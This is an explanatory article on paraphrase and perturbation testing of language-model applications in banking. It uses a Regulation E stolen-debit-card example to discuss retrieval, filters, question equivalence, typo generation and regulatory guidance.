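# Paraphrase and Perturbation Testing of Language Models in Financial Services

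## Why the wording of a question can change a language model's answer

Paraphrase and perturbation testing checks whether software built on a language model gives the same answer when the same question is worded differently. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. A tester starts with an original question, called the seed question, and writes variants that rephrase, reorder or misspell it. The tester then submits the seed question and its variants and compares the answers. An answer flip occurs when two wordings ask the same thing but the answers differ in substance. Flips matter in financial services because the law fixes the answers to many questions that customers and staff ask.

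### A stolen debit card

Take a customer of an American bank who has had a debit card stolen. The customer told the bank five business days after finding out, and asks how much of the loss they must bear. The answer is in Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, whose current text is in eCFR's *Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, part of the government's online edition of its regulations. A customer who notifies the bank within two business days of learning of the theft bears at most $50. For a customer who takes longer, the ceiling rises to $500, and the sum owed depends on when the thief used the card:

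liability = the lesser of $500 and (the lesser of $50 and *A*) + *B*

Here *A* is what the thief took within the two business days, and *B* is what the thief took after those two days but before the customer gave notice. The bank may count *B* only if it establishes that notice within the two days would have prevented those transfers.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which interprets the rule, gives two examples of late notice in its *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers*. If the thief takes $100 within the two days and $600 afterwards, the customer owes $500. If the amounts are reversed, the customer owes at most $150. So the right reply to our customer is "up to $500, depending on when the money went". A hospital stay or extended travel lengthens the deadline, and state law or the account agreement can lower the sum. A customer who leaves a transfer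 on a bank statement unreported for more than 60 days faces unlimited liability for what the thief takes after that. Carelessness, such as writing the PIN on the card, does not increase what the customer owes.

Suppose two customers ask the bank's chat assistant the same question in different words. One writes, "A thief stole my debit card. I told you five business days after I found out. How much of the loss must I bear?" The other writes, "It took me five business days to let you know after I noticed someone had stolen my debit card. How much of the money won't I get back?" The facts and the law are the same in both cases, yet the assistant could tell the first customer "up to $500" and the second "no more than $50". These replies are invented, but ordinary model behavior could produce them.

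### From prompt to answer

A model's prompt is the text it receives, and the customer's question is usually a small part of it. The firm's fixed instructions come first ("You are an assistant for retail customers; answer briefly; do not give legal advice"), and the software often adds earlier messages from the conversation and passages from the firm's documents.

A language model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation using all the text so far. Because every token of the prompt enters each calculation, any rewording shifts the probabilities, though usually by too little to notice.

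Rewording a question can change the answer when two continuations have similar probabilities. Suppose the model has written "The most you can lose is $". Under the first wording, it gives "500" a probability of 0.52 and "50" a probability of 0.44. Under the second, the probabilities are 0.47 and 0.49. Software that always picks the most likely token now prints a different sum, although neither probability moved by more than five points. The same shift would not have changed the answer if "500" had started at 0.98. Changed answers should therefore cluster on questions where the top continuations are nearly tied, and a firm cannot identify those questions from a single confident-sounding reply. When a model writes out its reasoning first, the wording can also affect an early step. If that step treats the stolen card as a credit card, the later steps tend to build on the mistake.

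Prompt sensitivity is the degree to which an answer changes when the wording of the prompt changes but its meaning does not. It differs from repeat-run noise, which is the variation in answers when someone submits exactly the same text more than once. Much of that noise arises because the software draws each token at random, in proportion to the probability the model assigns it. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. In the Association of Banks in Singapore's *Handbook on Generative AI Guardrails in Banking* (2025), a working group of ten banks suggests setting it to zero for tools that summarise documents. The most likely token is then chosen each time, but a new wording can still change which token is most likely.

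### Where the wording enters

Changes in wording can affect how a model processes a prompt. A misspelling splits a word into different tokens, so the model receives different input for "stolen" and "stoeln", although a good model usually still interprets the word correctly. The order of the facts can matter too. In the first wording above, the delay has its own sentence; in the second, it comes before the description of what happened. The wording of the bank's instructions matters as well. An instruction to "answer in one sentence" might make the model omit the condition about timing for every customer, where "answer briefly" would have kept it.

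Many applications run a document search before the model reads anything. The firm splits its policies and help pages into passages, and a second model turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software does the same to the customer's question, ranks the passages by how close their numbers are to the question's, and pastes the top few into the prompt. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. Because the software keeps only the top few passages, a small change in wording can leave the relevant rule out of the prompt. If the software keeps three passages, and the passage on late notice ranks third for "How much of the loss must I bear?" but fourth for "How much of the money won't I get back?", then the second customer's prompt does not contain the rule. It may instead contain a page on stolen credit cards, for which US law caps the customer's liability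 at $50 even when the report comes late. A model that follows that page correctly will give the wrong answer.

*Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of failure, in which the search returns documents that are similar in meaning but irrelevant, and the model gives a confident, unsupported answer. It also describes a second kind, in which the search finds the right documents but the answer leaves out a key condition. For the stolen card, such an answer would quote the $50 limit but omit the two-day condition.

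Filters can also change the answer. A bank may screen questions before they reach the main model, and the Singapore handbook describes several ways to do so. Some filters look for particular phrases and respond by fixed rule, while others score the text or pass it to another model. A filter might send a customer who writes "someone had stolen" to the fraud-reporting form, but refuse a question containing "loss" and "bear" because it looks like a request for legal advice. The Association of Banks in Singapore also says a filter may replace undesirable terms and have another language model rephrase the prompt. The main model then does not receive the customer's original wording, but a paraphrase that may not have been tested. Output filters can reject an answer, have the model rewrite it or add a qualification.

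Finally, wording can change the form of the output. "How much must I bear?" can lead the model to give a sum with conditions, whereas "Am I covered?" can lead it to answer yes or no, though neither yes nor no fits our customer well. The form matters more if another program reads the answer. Suppose that program copies the first dollar amount it finds into the customer's file. It would record $500 from "You may owe up to $500, because you missed the deadline for the $50 limit" but $50 from "The $50 limit no longer applies, so you may owe up to $500." Both sentences are correct, but the second puts the wrong amount in the file.

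An application can be less stable under rewording than any of its parts, because the chances of a change at each stage add up. If a rewording had a 2% chance of causing a material change at each of the four stages, and the stages were independent, the probability of no material change at any of them would be 0.98⁴, or about 92%. This figure is only a guide, because real stages are not independent and a later one sometimes corrects a change made by an earlier one.

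### Why the model alone is the wrong thing to test

For a bank, the application is the whole system that a customer or analyst uses: the model, the fixed instructions, the document search, the filters and the output checks. A firm that sends its variants directly to the model can learn about the first of the four places but little about the others.

Payzun and colleagues at Prometeia, a consultancy that has validated generative AI for financial institutions, argue that no such system should go into production on benchmark scores alone. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions for comparing models. They say it samples a model's performance on known kinds of task but does not show whether one bank's application can handle that bank's documents, products and rules. In their view, a full evaluation should include tests of prompt sensitivity and of robustness to paraphrase and noisy input.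 They note that a system may do well on normal inputs and fail on paraphrased ones.

Their account of how to find the cause is more useful to a tester. A black-box test uses only the question and the final answer, which is enough to detect a flip. A grey-box test also uses some of the intermediate results, such as the passages that the search returned. A white-box test uses the full record of steps. In a replay, the tester holds one component fixed and runs the case again. For the stolen card, the tester would supply the passages retrieved for the first wording with both wordings. If the two answers now agree, the search caused the flip, and changing the model would probably waste money. If they still disagree, the search is at most part of the problem.

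Payzun and colleagues report no experiments, so we cannot tell from their paper how many flips come from the search and how many from the model. Whatever the split, there is a case for testing the application, because a test that bypasses the search cannot detect flips that the search causes. Testing the bare model is still useful because it is cheaper and lets a bank compare suppliers before it has built anything, which is the use that Payzun and colleagues leave to benchmarks. They would treat a new model, search component, prompt template or filter as a controlled change that calls for fresh tests, because each can alter behaviour that the bank had already accepted.

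Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, takes a similar two-level approach. Its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* combines tests of the application's output with tests of components such as the document search, the input and output filters and the fixed instructions. The kit lists perturbation testing under bias in decision making, a narrower purpose than checking whether a factual answer stays the same when the wording changes.

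### The early measurements

Early studies found that bare models could be very sensitive to changes in the prompt. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2023) varied the formatting of prompts, such as separators, spacing and capital letters, but not the words. For one model, LLaMA-2-13B, accuracy on a task differed by as much as 76 percentage points between formats. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan, Malkin and colleagues (2024) reworded the instructions for 39 tasks and ran 20 models. They found that the wording could change which model performed best, and called for evaluation with many prompts instead of one. The size of both effects is now out of date, since LLaMA-2-13B is small and old, and some of the early variation came from the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang, Gu and colleagues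 (2025) tested newer models, including some from the GPT and Gemini families, and had a language model grade the meaning of the answers instead of requiring a rigid match. The variation between prompts shrank substantially. Newer models thus look a good deal steadier than the 2023 figures suggest, but some variation remained, and a bank cannot assume that each upgrade will reduce it. Payzun and colleagues warn that a newer model may score higher on a benchmark while its prompt sensitivity changes.

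### Who asks for such tests

American federal guidance gives banks little direct instruction here. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7, the letter that had guided how banks check their quantitative models since 2011. The Fed issued it jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The accompanying bulletin, OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), states that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and does not cover generative AI, which produces text, or agentic AI, which takes actions. However, an American Banker opinion article, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, quotes the guidance as saying that a bank's own risk management should still determine the controls on tools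 the guidance does not cover.

In the April bulletin, the agencies also promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative AI. The Daily Record (2026) reported in June, citing three unnamed sources, that examiners from the OCC and the Fed had begun asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending and sanctions screening, and to describe their controls and human oversight.

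On 4 November, the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners. The title is the current administration's term for AI. The OCC describes the framework as more applicable to generative and agentic systems, which the April guidance left out. Testing is one of its sixteen components, under the heading Assurance, which concerns evidence that controls keep working. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks.

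State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September 2026 their umbrella group published an AI playbook for examiners. It contains questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). The payments news site PYMNTS reported that the playbook covers generative AI (*State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists*, 2026). By mid-November, state regulators were making AI oversight part of routine supervision, with expectations for how banks document their use of AI (PYMNTS, *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process*, 2026).

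Singapore's banks have been more specific about wording. The industry's handbook on guardrails has a cover date of May 2025 but came out in March 2026, according to the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, alongside a toolkit from the Monetary Authority of Singapore on managing AI risk. The handbook recommends that banks test alternative phrasings of their fixed instructions. Before a tool that summarises documents goes live, testers should try to mislead it and check that its summaries stay accurate when users vary their suggestions or the wording of their prompts. The handbook also suggests that banks consider measuring how well a model maintains its performance under perturbations, with a metric such as a "robustness score".

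The handbook describes its summarisation guardrails as neither prescriptive nor exhaustive, and the control that mentions a robustness score gives no formula or pass mark. A bank that wants such a score has to decide for itself which wordings of the stolen-card question count as the same question, and whether "up to $500" and "$150 at most" count as different answers.

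## When two wordings ask the same financial question

A changed answer is a defect only if the new wording asks the same question. Suppose a bank rewords the stolen-card question and the assistant's answer changes from "up to $500" to "no more than $50". If the new wording still describes a customer who waited five business days, the bank has found a defect. If the rewording changed five days to one, the new answer is correct and the test is wrong.

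Testers therefore need an exact definition of equivalence. Two wordings are equivalent for a task if they have the same correct answer under the applicable rule or policy, and a rewording that meets this condition is a meaning-preserving change. The correct answer includes the rule behind it and any conditions, as well as the figure. Otherwise, a question about a stolen debit card reported the next day would be equivalent to one about a stolen credit card, because the customer's liability is capped at $50 in both cases.

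Equivalence also depends on the task. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), a paper on filters that score text for safety, treats "Let's move on to another topic" as a paraphrase of "I cannot assist with that." A safety filter should score the two alike, but a customer asking for a refund would take them as different replies.

*Exploring coherence of LLMs in multilingual question answering* defines two questions as equivalent if they have the same information-seeking intent and their answers are interchangeable, which is close to the definition above. In banking, the second condition is easier to apply because a rule or policy determines the answer, whereas a tester can only guess at a stranger's intent.

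### Similar words, close embeddings and the customer's intention

Shared words are a poor guide to whether two questions ask the same thing. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, define lexical overlap as the number of words two texts share, divided by the length of the shorter text. "Can I withdraw my money?" and "Can I withdraw my money without a penalty?" can have different answers, yet they score 1.0, the maximum, because the longer question contains every word of the shorter one. The two wordings of our customer's stolen-card question, "How much of the loss must I bear?" and "How much of the money won't I get back?", must have the same answer, but they score only about 0.58, even with the facts that precede them included. Faghih and colleagues used overlap only to discard paraphrases that were too close to the original to make a useful test.

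Embeddings, the lists of numbers that document search uses to rank passages, are no more reliable a guide. Two texts on the same subject tend to have similar embeddings even when their meanings differ. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of how rewording affects models that grade other models' output, reports an average similarity of 0.93 between its prompt variants, well above a commonly used threshold of 0.80. The researchers still had people check separately whether the variants set the same task, which was sensible because the average can be high even if a few pairs set different tasks.

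Negation is a particular worry because it inverts a sentence's meaning. *JSTS-Neg* (2026), which introduces a Japanese dataset for testing negation, notes that few sentence-similarity datasets focus on it. A bank that bases its similarity threshold on datasets without that focus has little evidence that the threshold will separate two questions that differ only by a "not".

Customers may also type something they didn't mean. US banks must generally report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. Suppose a customer who has deposited $1,500 in cash asks whether the bank must report it, but types "$15,000" by mistake. The correct answer to the typed question is yes, although the actual deposit needs no report. A tester who introduces this typo has changed the question and must change the expected answer too. If the customer types "$1,5000", the amount is garbled, and the right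 response is to ask which amount is correct. Typing "$1,600" instead of "$1,500" changes the amount but not the answer, so it is harmless for this question.

### Some hard cases

Replacing "interest rate" with "APR" in a question can change the correct answer. The APR, or annual percentage rate, is the yearly cost of a loan including certain fees. Suppose a lender makes a one-year loan of $10,000 at 6% interest and deducts a $200 fee at the start. The borrower receives $9,800 and repays $10,600, so the APR is 800/9,800, or about 8.2%. On US credit cards, the APR generally leaves fees out, so the two wordings usually have the same answer. A tester therefore has to consider the product and can't rely on a general list of synonyms.

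The two withdrawal questions need different answers for a customer with a certificate of deposit, a savings account that pays a fixed rate for a fixed term. The customer can usually withdraw early but usually pays a penalty. A good answer to the shorter question is "Yes, but you will lose three months' interest", while a good answer to the longer one is "No, you will lose three months' interest". Both replies give the same facts, so a tester who compares only the first word will wrongly conclude that the model contradicted itself. A tester who compares only the penalty will miss a wrong "yes" to the longer question.

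"At least" and "more than" differ only at the boundary, so swapping them changes the correct answer under some rules but not others. A bank must generally report a cash deposit of "more than $10,000", but a question about deposits of "at least $10,000" needs a qualified answer, because a deposit of exactly $10,000 falls outside the rule. If an account waives its monthly fee for balances of $1,500 or more, however, the answer is yes to both "Will I avoid the fee if I keep at least $1,500?" and "Will I avoid the fee if I keep more than $1,500?"

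The rule also determines whether a dropped "not" matters. Without the "not" in "I did not authorize the withdrawal", the liability limits in Regulation E no longer apply, but removing it from "I had not written my PIN on the card" does not change the customer's liability, because carelessness does not increase it.

Some questions presuppose an answer. Our customer might ask, "Since I can't lose more than $50, when will you refund the rest?" This assumes a $50 limit, but the true limit is still up to $500. A tester may use this wording to check whether the model knows the limit, provided that the expected answer includes the correction. A reply that gave an accurate refund date without correcting the assumption would be wrong.

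A distressed customer who writes "Please help me, that was my rent" has the same legal limit on liability as a calm one, but the best reply may differ. It might begin by blocking the card, or offer a person to talk to. The tester should therefore compare the limit stated in each reply and let the rest vary. But "I was in hospital, and I'm terrified" also adds a relevant fact, because a hospital stay extends the deadline for giving notice.

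### A chain of small edits

A small change to a question should sometimes change the answer, as a thought experiment shows.

Suppose the thief takes $100 on the first business day after our customer learns of the theft and $600 on the morning of the third. The bank can show that notice within two days would have prevented the second withdrawal. A tester then changes only the number in the customer's message, from "I told you one business day after I found out" to "two", "three", "four" and "five", with each call coming in the afternoon. The correct answers are $50, $50, $500, $500 and $500. The edits are equally small, but only the one from "two" to "three" changes the answer, because it moves the customer past the deadline.

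The argument holds whatever the figures. Let *q*₀, *q*₁, …, *q*ₙ be any chain of questions in which each differs from the one before by a single tiny edit, and suppose the correct answer to *q*₀ is $50 and the correct answer to *q*ₙ is $500. Let *q*ₖ be the first question whose correct answer is not $50. The correct answer to *q*ₖ₋₁ is still $50, so the single edit between the two changed the correct answer. This is true however small the edits are. A chain that proceeds letter by letter will pass through garbled text, but the right response to garbled text is a request for clarification, which also differs from "$50".

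An application should change its answer when, and only when, the meaning of the question changes. It fails if it gives different answers for two wordings of "five business days", or if it keeps its answer when "two" becomes "three". An application that never changed its answer after a small edit would give *q*₀ and *q*ₙ the same answer, and would be wrong about at least one of them.

Chains of paraphrases also cause problems for the people who check variants. If "a couple of days" in a message becomes "a few days", then "several days", then "about a week", a reviewer might accept each step as a fair paraphrase, but nobody would accept the last version as a paraphrase of the first. When every step preserves equivalence as defined above, the first and last versions must have the same correct answer. Reviewers' judgements of equivalence don't carry over in this way, because the small differences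 they tolerate at each step can add up to a large one.

Plain mistakes accumulate in the same way. If each rewording had an independent 2% chance of altering the meaning unnoticed, a chain of ten would keep the original meaning only about 82% of the time. The remedy is to compare every variant with the seed question, as Faghih and colleagues did, rather than only with the previous variant.

### Synonyms, antonyms and "right?"

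Some common rewordings can change a model's answer to a yes/no question. *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency* (Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues, LREC 2026) tested four of them on several open-source and commercial models: replacing words with synonyms, replacing words with antonyms, adding an expression that seeks agreement, and making that expression stronger. Many models became more likely to answer "Yes" when the question sought agreement, and the models were particularly vulnerable to antonyms. Some of these tendencies were already present after a model's initial training on text, and later training did not fully remove them.

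In an earlier paper, *Analyzing How Question Expressions Change the Answer Tendencies of Large Language Models*, the same team (Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues, 2025) compared the probabilities that models gave to "Yes" and "No" before and after each rewording. This comparison can detect a shift even when the answer stays the same. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt reduced the effect.

Only some of the four patterns preserve meaning in the way a bank needs. Replacing a word with a synonym preserves it if the applicable rule treats both words alike. Regulation E treats "lost" and "stolen" alike, so one can replace the other, but swapping "interest rate" and "APR" often changes the question.

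Replacing a word with its antonym normally reverses the correct answer to a yes-or-no question. If the correct answer to "Was this withdrawal authorized?" is no, the correct answer to "Was this withdrawal unauthorized?" is yes. A model that gives the same answer to both questions has made an error, and a tester who counts every change from "no" to "yes" as an inconsistency will penalize correct answers. The reversal is reliable only for exact opposites. A moderate fee is neither high nor low, so the correct answer to both "Is this fee high?" and "Is this fee low?" is no.

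*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models leaned towards "no" whether it meant agreement or disagreement. In English, turning a neutral choice between A and B into a yes/no question raised the number of answers equivalent to B by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, likewise attributes the bias to the form of the question, not to a shift in moral judgment. A change between "yes" and "no" is therefore weak evidence about what a model would conclude if it could answer in a full sentence.

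*Prompting from the bench* (2025) comes closer to a bank's concerns, because its questions are about the ordinary meaning of legal language. The researchers put 138 scenarios to 15 models in nine wordings each. In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of scenario and model, the model gave both possible judgments across the nine wordings. A wording that used negation caused the largest shift in five of the 15 models. These results are severe, but a single differing judgment is enough to make a combination inconsistent, and testing nine wordings gives many chances for one to occur.

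Wording a question to seek agreement doesn't change the law that applies. The customer's bank should answer no to both "The most I can lose is $50, right?" and "Is $50 the most I can lose?" Stronger wording doesn't change the answer either, so these two patterns are the cleanest tests of the four.

The choice of expression still needs care because it can change the question. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, put 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat, to 106 models. Agreement averaged 27.3 percentage points higher when a statement ended with "maybe?" than when it ended with "right?". Parikh attributes part of the gap to a change in meaning, since "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" can mean that Luna might be the better choice. With a wording that limits this reading, the gap fell to 20.6 points. By the same logic, "The most I can lose is $50, maybe?" is a doubtful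 variant, because $50 might be the limit for some customers.

Parikh's results also complicate Takayama and colleagues' finding that agreement-seeking language makes models more likely to answer "Yes". Compared with a neutral question, "right?" raised agreement by 4 points in GPT-3.5-Turbo but lowered it by 28 in the much newer GPT-6.1 Sol, and the effect shifted in the same direction in five of the six main model families. Its size also depended on the neutral question. Across all models, "right?" lowered agreement by an average of 7.1 points compared with "Is Luna the better choice?" and 17.0 compared with "Should I go with Luna?". Takayama's finding may therefore hold mainly for older models or for particular wordings. Parikh's questions were about cat names, which have no correct answer, so a bank cannot use the figures to estimate how often "right?" would lead a model to misstate a legal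 limit.

### Checking that two wordings are equivalent

The simplest check is an exact match on the details that most often decide an answer. A program extracts the amounts, dates, deadlines, negations and product names from both wordings and rejects the pair if any differ, so it always catches a change from $1,500 to $15,000. It must first convert equal values to the same form, so that "$1.5k" matches "$1,500". Even then, it will reject some good variants, such as "the next business day" for "one business day later", and it will miss differences in terms that aren't on its list.

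A two-way entailment test compares whole sentences. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. For questions, the tester checks whether a complete answer to either one would also answer the other. "You can withdraw without a penalty" entails "you can withdraw," but the second does not entail the first, so the pair fails. "More than $10,000" and "at least $10,000" fail for the same reason. Faghih and colleagues ran a small model trained to recognize entailment on each pair in both directions and required a score of at least 0.75 each way.

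*BALAR* (2026) relaxes the test. An LLM judge, a language model that grades or compares texts, labels each direction as entailment, neutral or contradiction. The researchers accept a pair of answers if at least one direction is an entailment and neither is a contradiction, so an answer can omit minor details and still pass. That suits the puzzles they were scoring, but a bank that applied the same rule to its questions would accept the two withdrawal questions as equivalent.

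A tester can also give an LLM judge both questions and the relevant rule, and ask whether the correct answer would be the same. This is the only automatic check that applies the definition itself, but the judge's verdict is also sensitive to how its prompt is worded. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* reports low agreement between judgments made under reworded instructions, and *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (2026) illustrates a judge answering "Yes" both to a statement and to its negation. A tester can guard against this by asking the judge once whether the answers would be the same and once whether they would differ, and sending contradictory verdicts to a person.

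Published agreement rates for these checks vary a good deal with the task:

- Faghih and colleagues combined an LLM judge with two-way entailment. People who reviewed about 1,250 pairs of questions agreed with the result on 92–98% of them, depending on the dataset.
- In a later paper, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, had several judges verify each rewording, and people agreed on 96.9–98.0% of 1,072 pairs.
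- *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026) had LLM judges score how far five answers agreed in meaning. They matched the consensus of two experts exactly in 66% of cases and came within one point in 91%.
- For *Hallucination-R1* (2026), at least three graduate students reviewed each of 500 rewordings, with instructions to reject any that added, removed or changed a key condition. On the paper's measure for a single paraphrase, 83% passed.

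The high figures come from general knowledge and mathematics, where a reviewer needs no knowledge of banking law to spot a changed question. They are also percentages of raw agreement, which can flatter a check when nearly all the pairs are good. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. If two reviewers each call 95% of pairs equivalent, they will agree by chance on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of them. If they actually agree on 97%, kappa is only about 0.68. The people who checked task equivalence for *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* reached a kappa of 0.78, which is substantial agreement, though they still disagreed in some cases.

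Even a small error rate in the test set can spoil a test of a good application. Suppose that 25 of 1,000 variants change the correct answer without anyone noticing, and that the application answers all 25 correctly. Suppose also that it flips on 3% of the other 975, or about 29. The tester will report 54 flips, nearly half of which are mistakes in the test set.

Expert review is the best way to catch variants that change the question, but its cost is a reason to use it selectively. Automatic checks can remove the obvious failures first. Compliance staff can then review a random sample of the variants that pass, plus every one that involves a deadline, a threshold or a defined term. The most direct method is to have one expert write the correct answer to the seed question and another write the correct answer to the variant, without either seeing the other's text. If the two answers differ,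 either the wording changed the question or the experts disagree about the rule, and the bank needs to settle which before it attributes an inconsistency to the model.

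## Building a set of rephrased, reordered and misspelled queries

A perturbation set consists of seed questions and their variants. To build one, a tester chooses the seed questions and the types of change, generates the variants, and checks that each means the same as its seed question. The tester then discards near-duplicates, records where each variant came from, and withholds part of the set from the application's developers.

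### Choosing the seed questions

Chat and call logs are the natural place to start because they record customers' questions in their own words. But they cover only what people have already asked, and the tester must first strip out names and account numbers. Complaints cover cases where something has gone wrong. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) took seed complaints from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's public database to test models that choose a remedy for each complainant. After filters for language, duplicates and length, the starting pool held 20,000 English-language complaints. A length filter may remove the very short and very long messages that an assistant handles worst.

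Policy documents can supply questions that are missing from the chat log. A tester can work through the liability limits in Regulation E and write a question for each branch, including rare ones such as the hospital stay. Few customers will ask about that, but the bank still has to answer correctly. Questions written this way tend to use the policy's vocabulary, so a document search finds the right passage unusually easily. An investment firm can use analysts' past requests instead of a chat log, although many of them have no single right answer.

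The tester should store each seed question with its correct answer, the rule behind the answer, the date that rule was last checked, and the facts that decide the answer. For our customer, those facts are that the card was a debit card, it was stolen, and the customer gave notice five business days after learning of the theft. The tester should review any variant that omits one of these facts.

### Types of change and their dangers

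Replacing words with synonyms tests whether the application depends on particular words, as a document search may. A synonym can change the meaning of a query if the original word has a specific legal or commercial meaning. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 rewrite 120 short passages, making one type of change at a time. People then checked whether each result followed the instruction, kept the meaning and sounded natural. They accepted 84% of GPT-4o's synonym variants and 71% of DeepSeek-V3's. About 45% of the rejected variants had changed the meaning, and most of the others sounded unnatural.

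Changing the sentence structure, such as by making an active sentence passive or putting the question first, tests whether the application still connects each fact to the right person and event. These rewrites can accidentally change a condition. For example, "I told you five business days after I found out" may become "I told you five business days after the theft", but the two-day deadline runs from when the customer learns of the theft. Reviewers accepted about three-quarters of the active-to-passive rewrites from both models.

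A change of register or reading level tests whether people who write casually, or who read with difficulty, get the same answer as people who write formally. Making text more formal was the safest change in Chataigner and colleagues' study, with acceptance rates of 92% and 89%. Shortening is much riskier, because a shorter question may omit a deciding fact. In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) imitated people who dictate their questions and tested five fairly small models on arithmetic, coding and multiple-choice questions. Casual spoken phrasing reduced accuracy by 7.4% in relative terms, and compressing the question reduced it by 24.1%. The drop from compression fell to 14.9% when the researchers kept only the rewrites that an LLM judge scored as still asking the same question, which suggests that a good part of the measured drop came from rewrites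 that had changed the question.

Dialect and second-language phrasing matter because a bank should give a customer who writes "How much I must pay?" the same answer as one who writes in standard English. Such variants can become caricatures, so a bank should ask people who speak the dialect, or who share the customer's first language, to review them. In Chataigner and colleagues' study, reviewers accepted 64% of GPT-4o's rewrites into African American English and 80% of DeepSeek's, and GPT-4o left about one passage in ten unchanged.

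Adding irrelevant details to a query tests whether the application can still find the question. In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Lou and Shin (2026) surrounded law-exam questions with sentences about beautiful scenery, and the accuracy of three small GPT models generally fell. They chose scenery because nobody could mistake it for a relevant fact, and they expected on-topic padding to lower accuracy more. For our customer, a harder test would mention a credit card that is safe at home, which has no bearing on the debit card but may lead the search to the credit-card page. The risk is that a supposedly irrelevant detail matters, as a hospital stay does.

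Reordering the facts in a query can change a model's answer. Hu and colleagues found that swapping the background and the question lowered accuracy on three sets of arithmetic problems by 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points. Testers need to check that reordering doesn't change the sequence of events, because that can change the correct answer. For example, if a customer writes "The thief took $600. I called you," swapping the sentences puts the withdrawal after the notice, so the customer wouldn't bear the loss.

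When an application chooses from a fixed list, such as the possible outcomes of a complaint, the tester should vary the order of the options. Priest scored one model's answers under all six orders of three remedies. Five options have 120 orders, so it is more practical to rotate the list until each option has appeared once in each position. An option such as "none of the above" has to stay last, and the tester must update the answer key to match each new order. Hu and colleagues found that shuffling the options changed average accuracy by less than one point. But average accuracy can stay stable even when many individual answers change, because gains on some questions can cancel losses on others.

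Customers don't see the order of retrieved documents, so a tester needs access to the application's intermediate steps to change it. Lou and Shin cite a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues, who found that models used information best at the beginning or end of a long prompt and worst in the middle. A tester can move the passage on late notice from first place to third and check whether the answer stays the same. Reordering is unsafe when the order affects the meaning, for instance when the prompt lists the newest version of a policy first.

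### An algorithm for typing errors

A program can easily produce typing errors in bulk and control exactly how many it makes. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents MulTypo, an algorithm designed to imitate human typing errors. The procedure below follows MulTypo but adds doubled letters, which Hu and colleagues also tested, and protects more of the text from changes.

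1. Mark the protected text, which the program must not touch: amounts, dates, deadlines, negations and product names.
2. Multiply the number of words in the question by the chosen error rate and round the result. At a rate of 10%, the 24-word stolen-card question gets two errors.
3. Pick an unprotected word at random, with a probability proportional to the square root of its length. An eight-letter word is then twice as likely to be picked as a two-letter one.
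4. Pick a letter in that word, favoring the middle and the end, where people make more mistakes.
5. Replace the letter with one from a neighboring key, drop it, double it, or swap it with the next letter.
6. Halve the word's chance of being picked again, so that the errors spread out, and return to step 3 until the question has its full number.

MulTypo swaps two letters only when a touch typist would type them with different hands, because such slips happen when one hand gets ahead of the other. A bank might also check the misspelled queries against a dictionary, since a single typo can turn one real word into another. On an American keyboard, D is next to S, so "card" can become "cars".

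Zhao and colleagues protect numbers, whether in digits or words. Negations need protection as well. In one of Lou and Shin's misspelled questions, "do not apply" became "do nt apply". Most readers would recover the "not", but a tester can't be sure that a garbled negation leaves the question's meaning unchanged. Protecting these terms leaves out errors that real customers make, such as mistyped amounts and product names. Those cases belong in the set as seed questions with their own expected answers.

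The method used to generate typos affects the result. In English, people judged an average of 10 out of 15 MulTypo sentences to be natural, compared with 4.8 out of 15 from a simpler program that ignored keyboard layout. Zhao and colleagues then gave a Gemma model mathematics problems containing typos. At an error rate of 70%, it scored 38.8% with MulTypo's errors, 12.0% with the simpler program's, and 16.4% with errors collected from Wikipedia's edit history, although that collection also includes substitutions of whole words. At an error rate of 10%, the respective scores were much closer, at 53.8%, 46.9% and 53.3%. Tests that add random letter errors will probably overstate the harm that ordinary typos do.

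### How much accuracy typing errors cost

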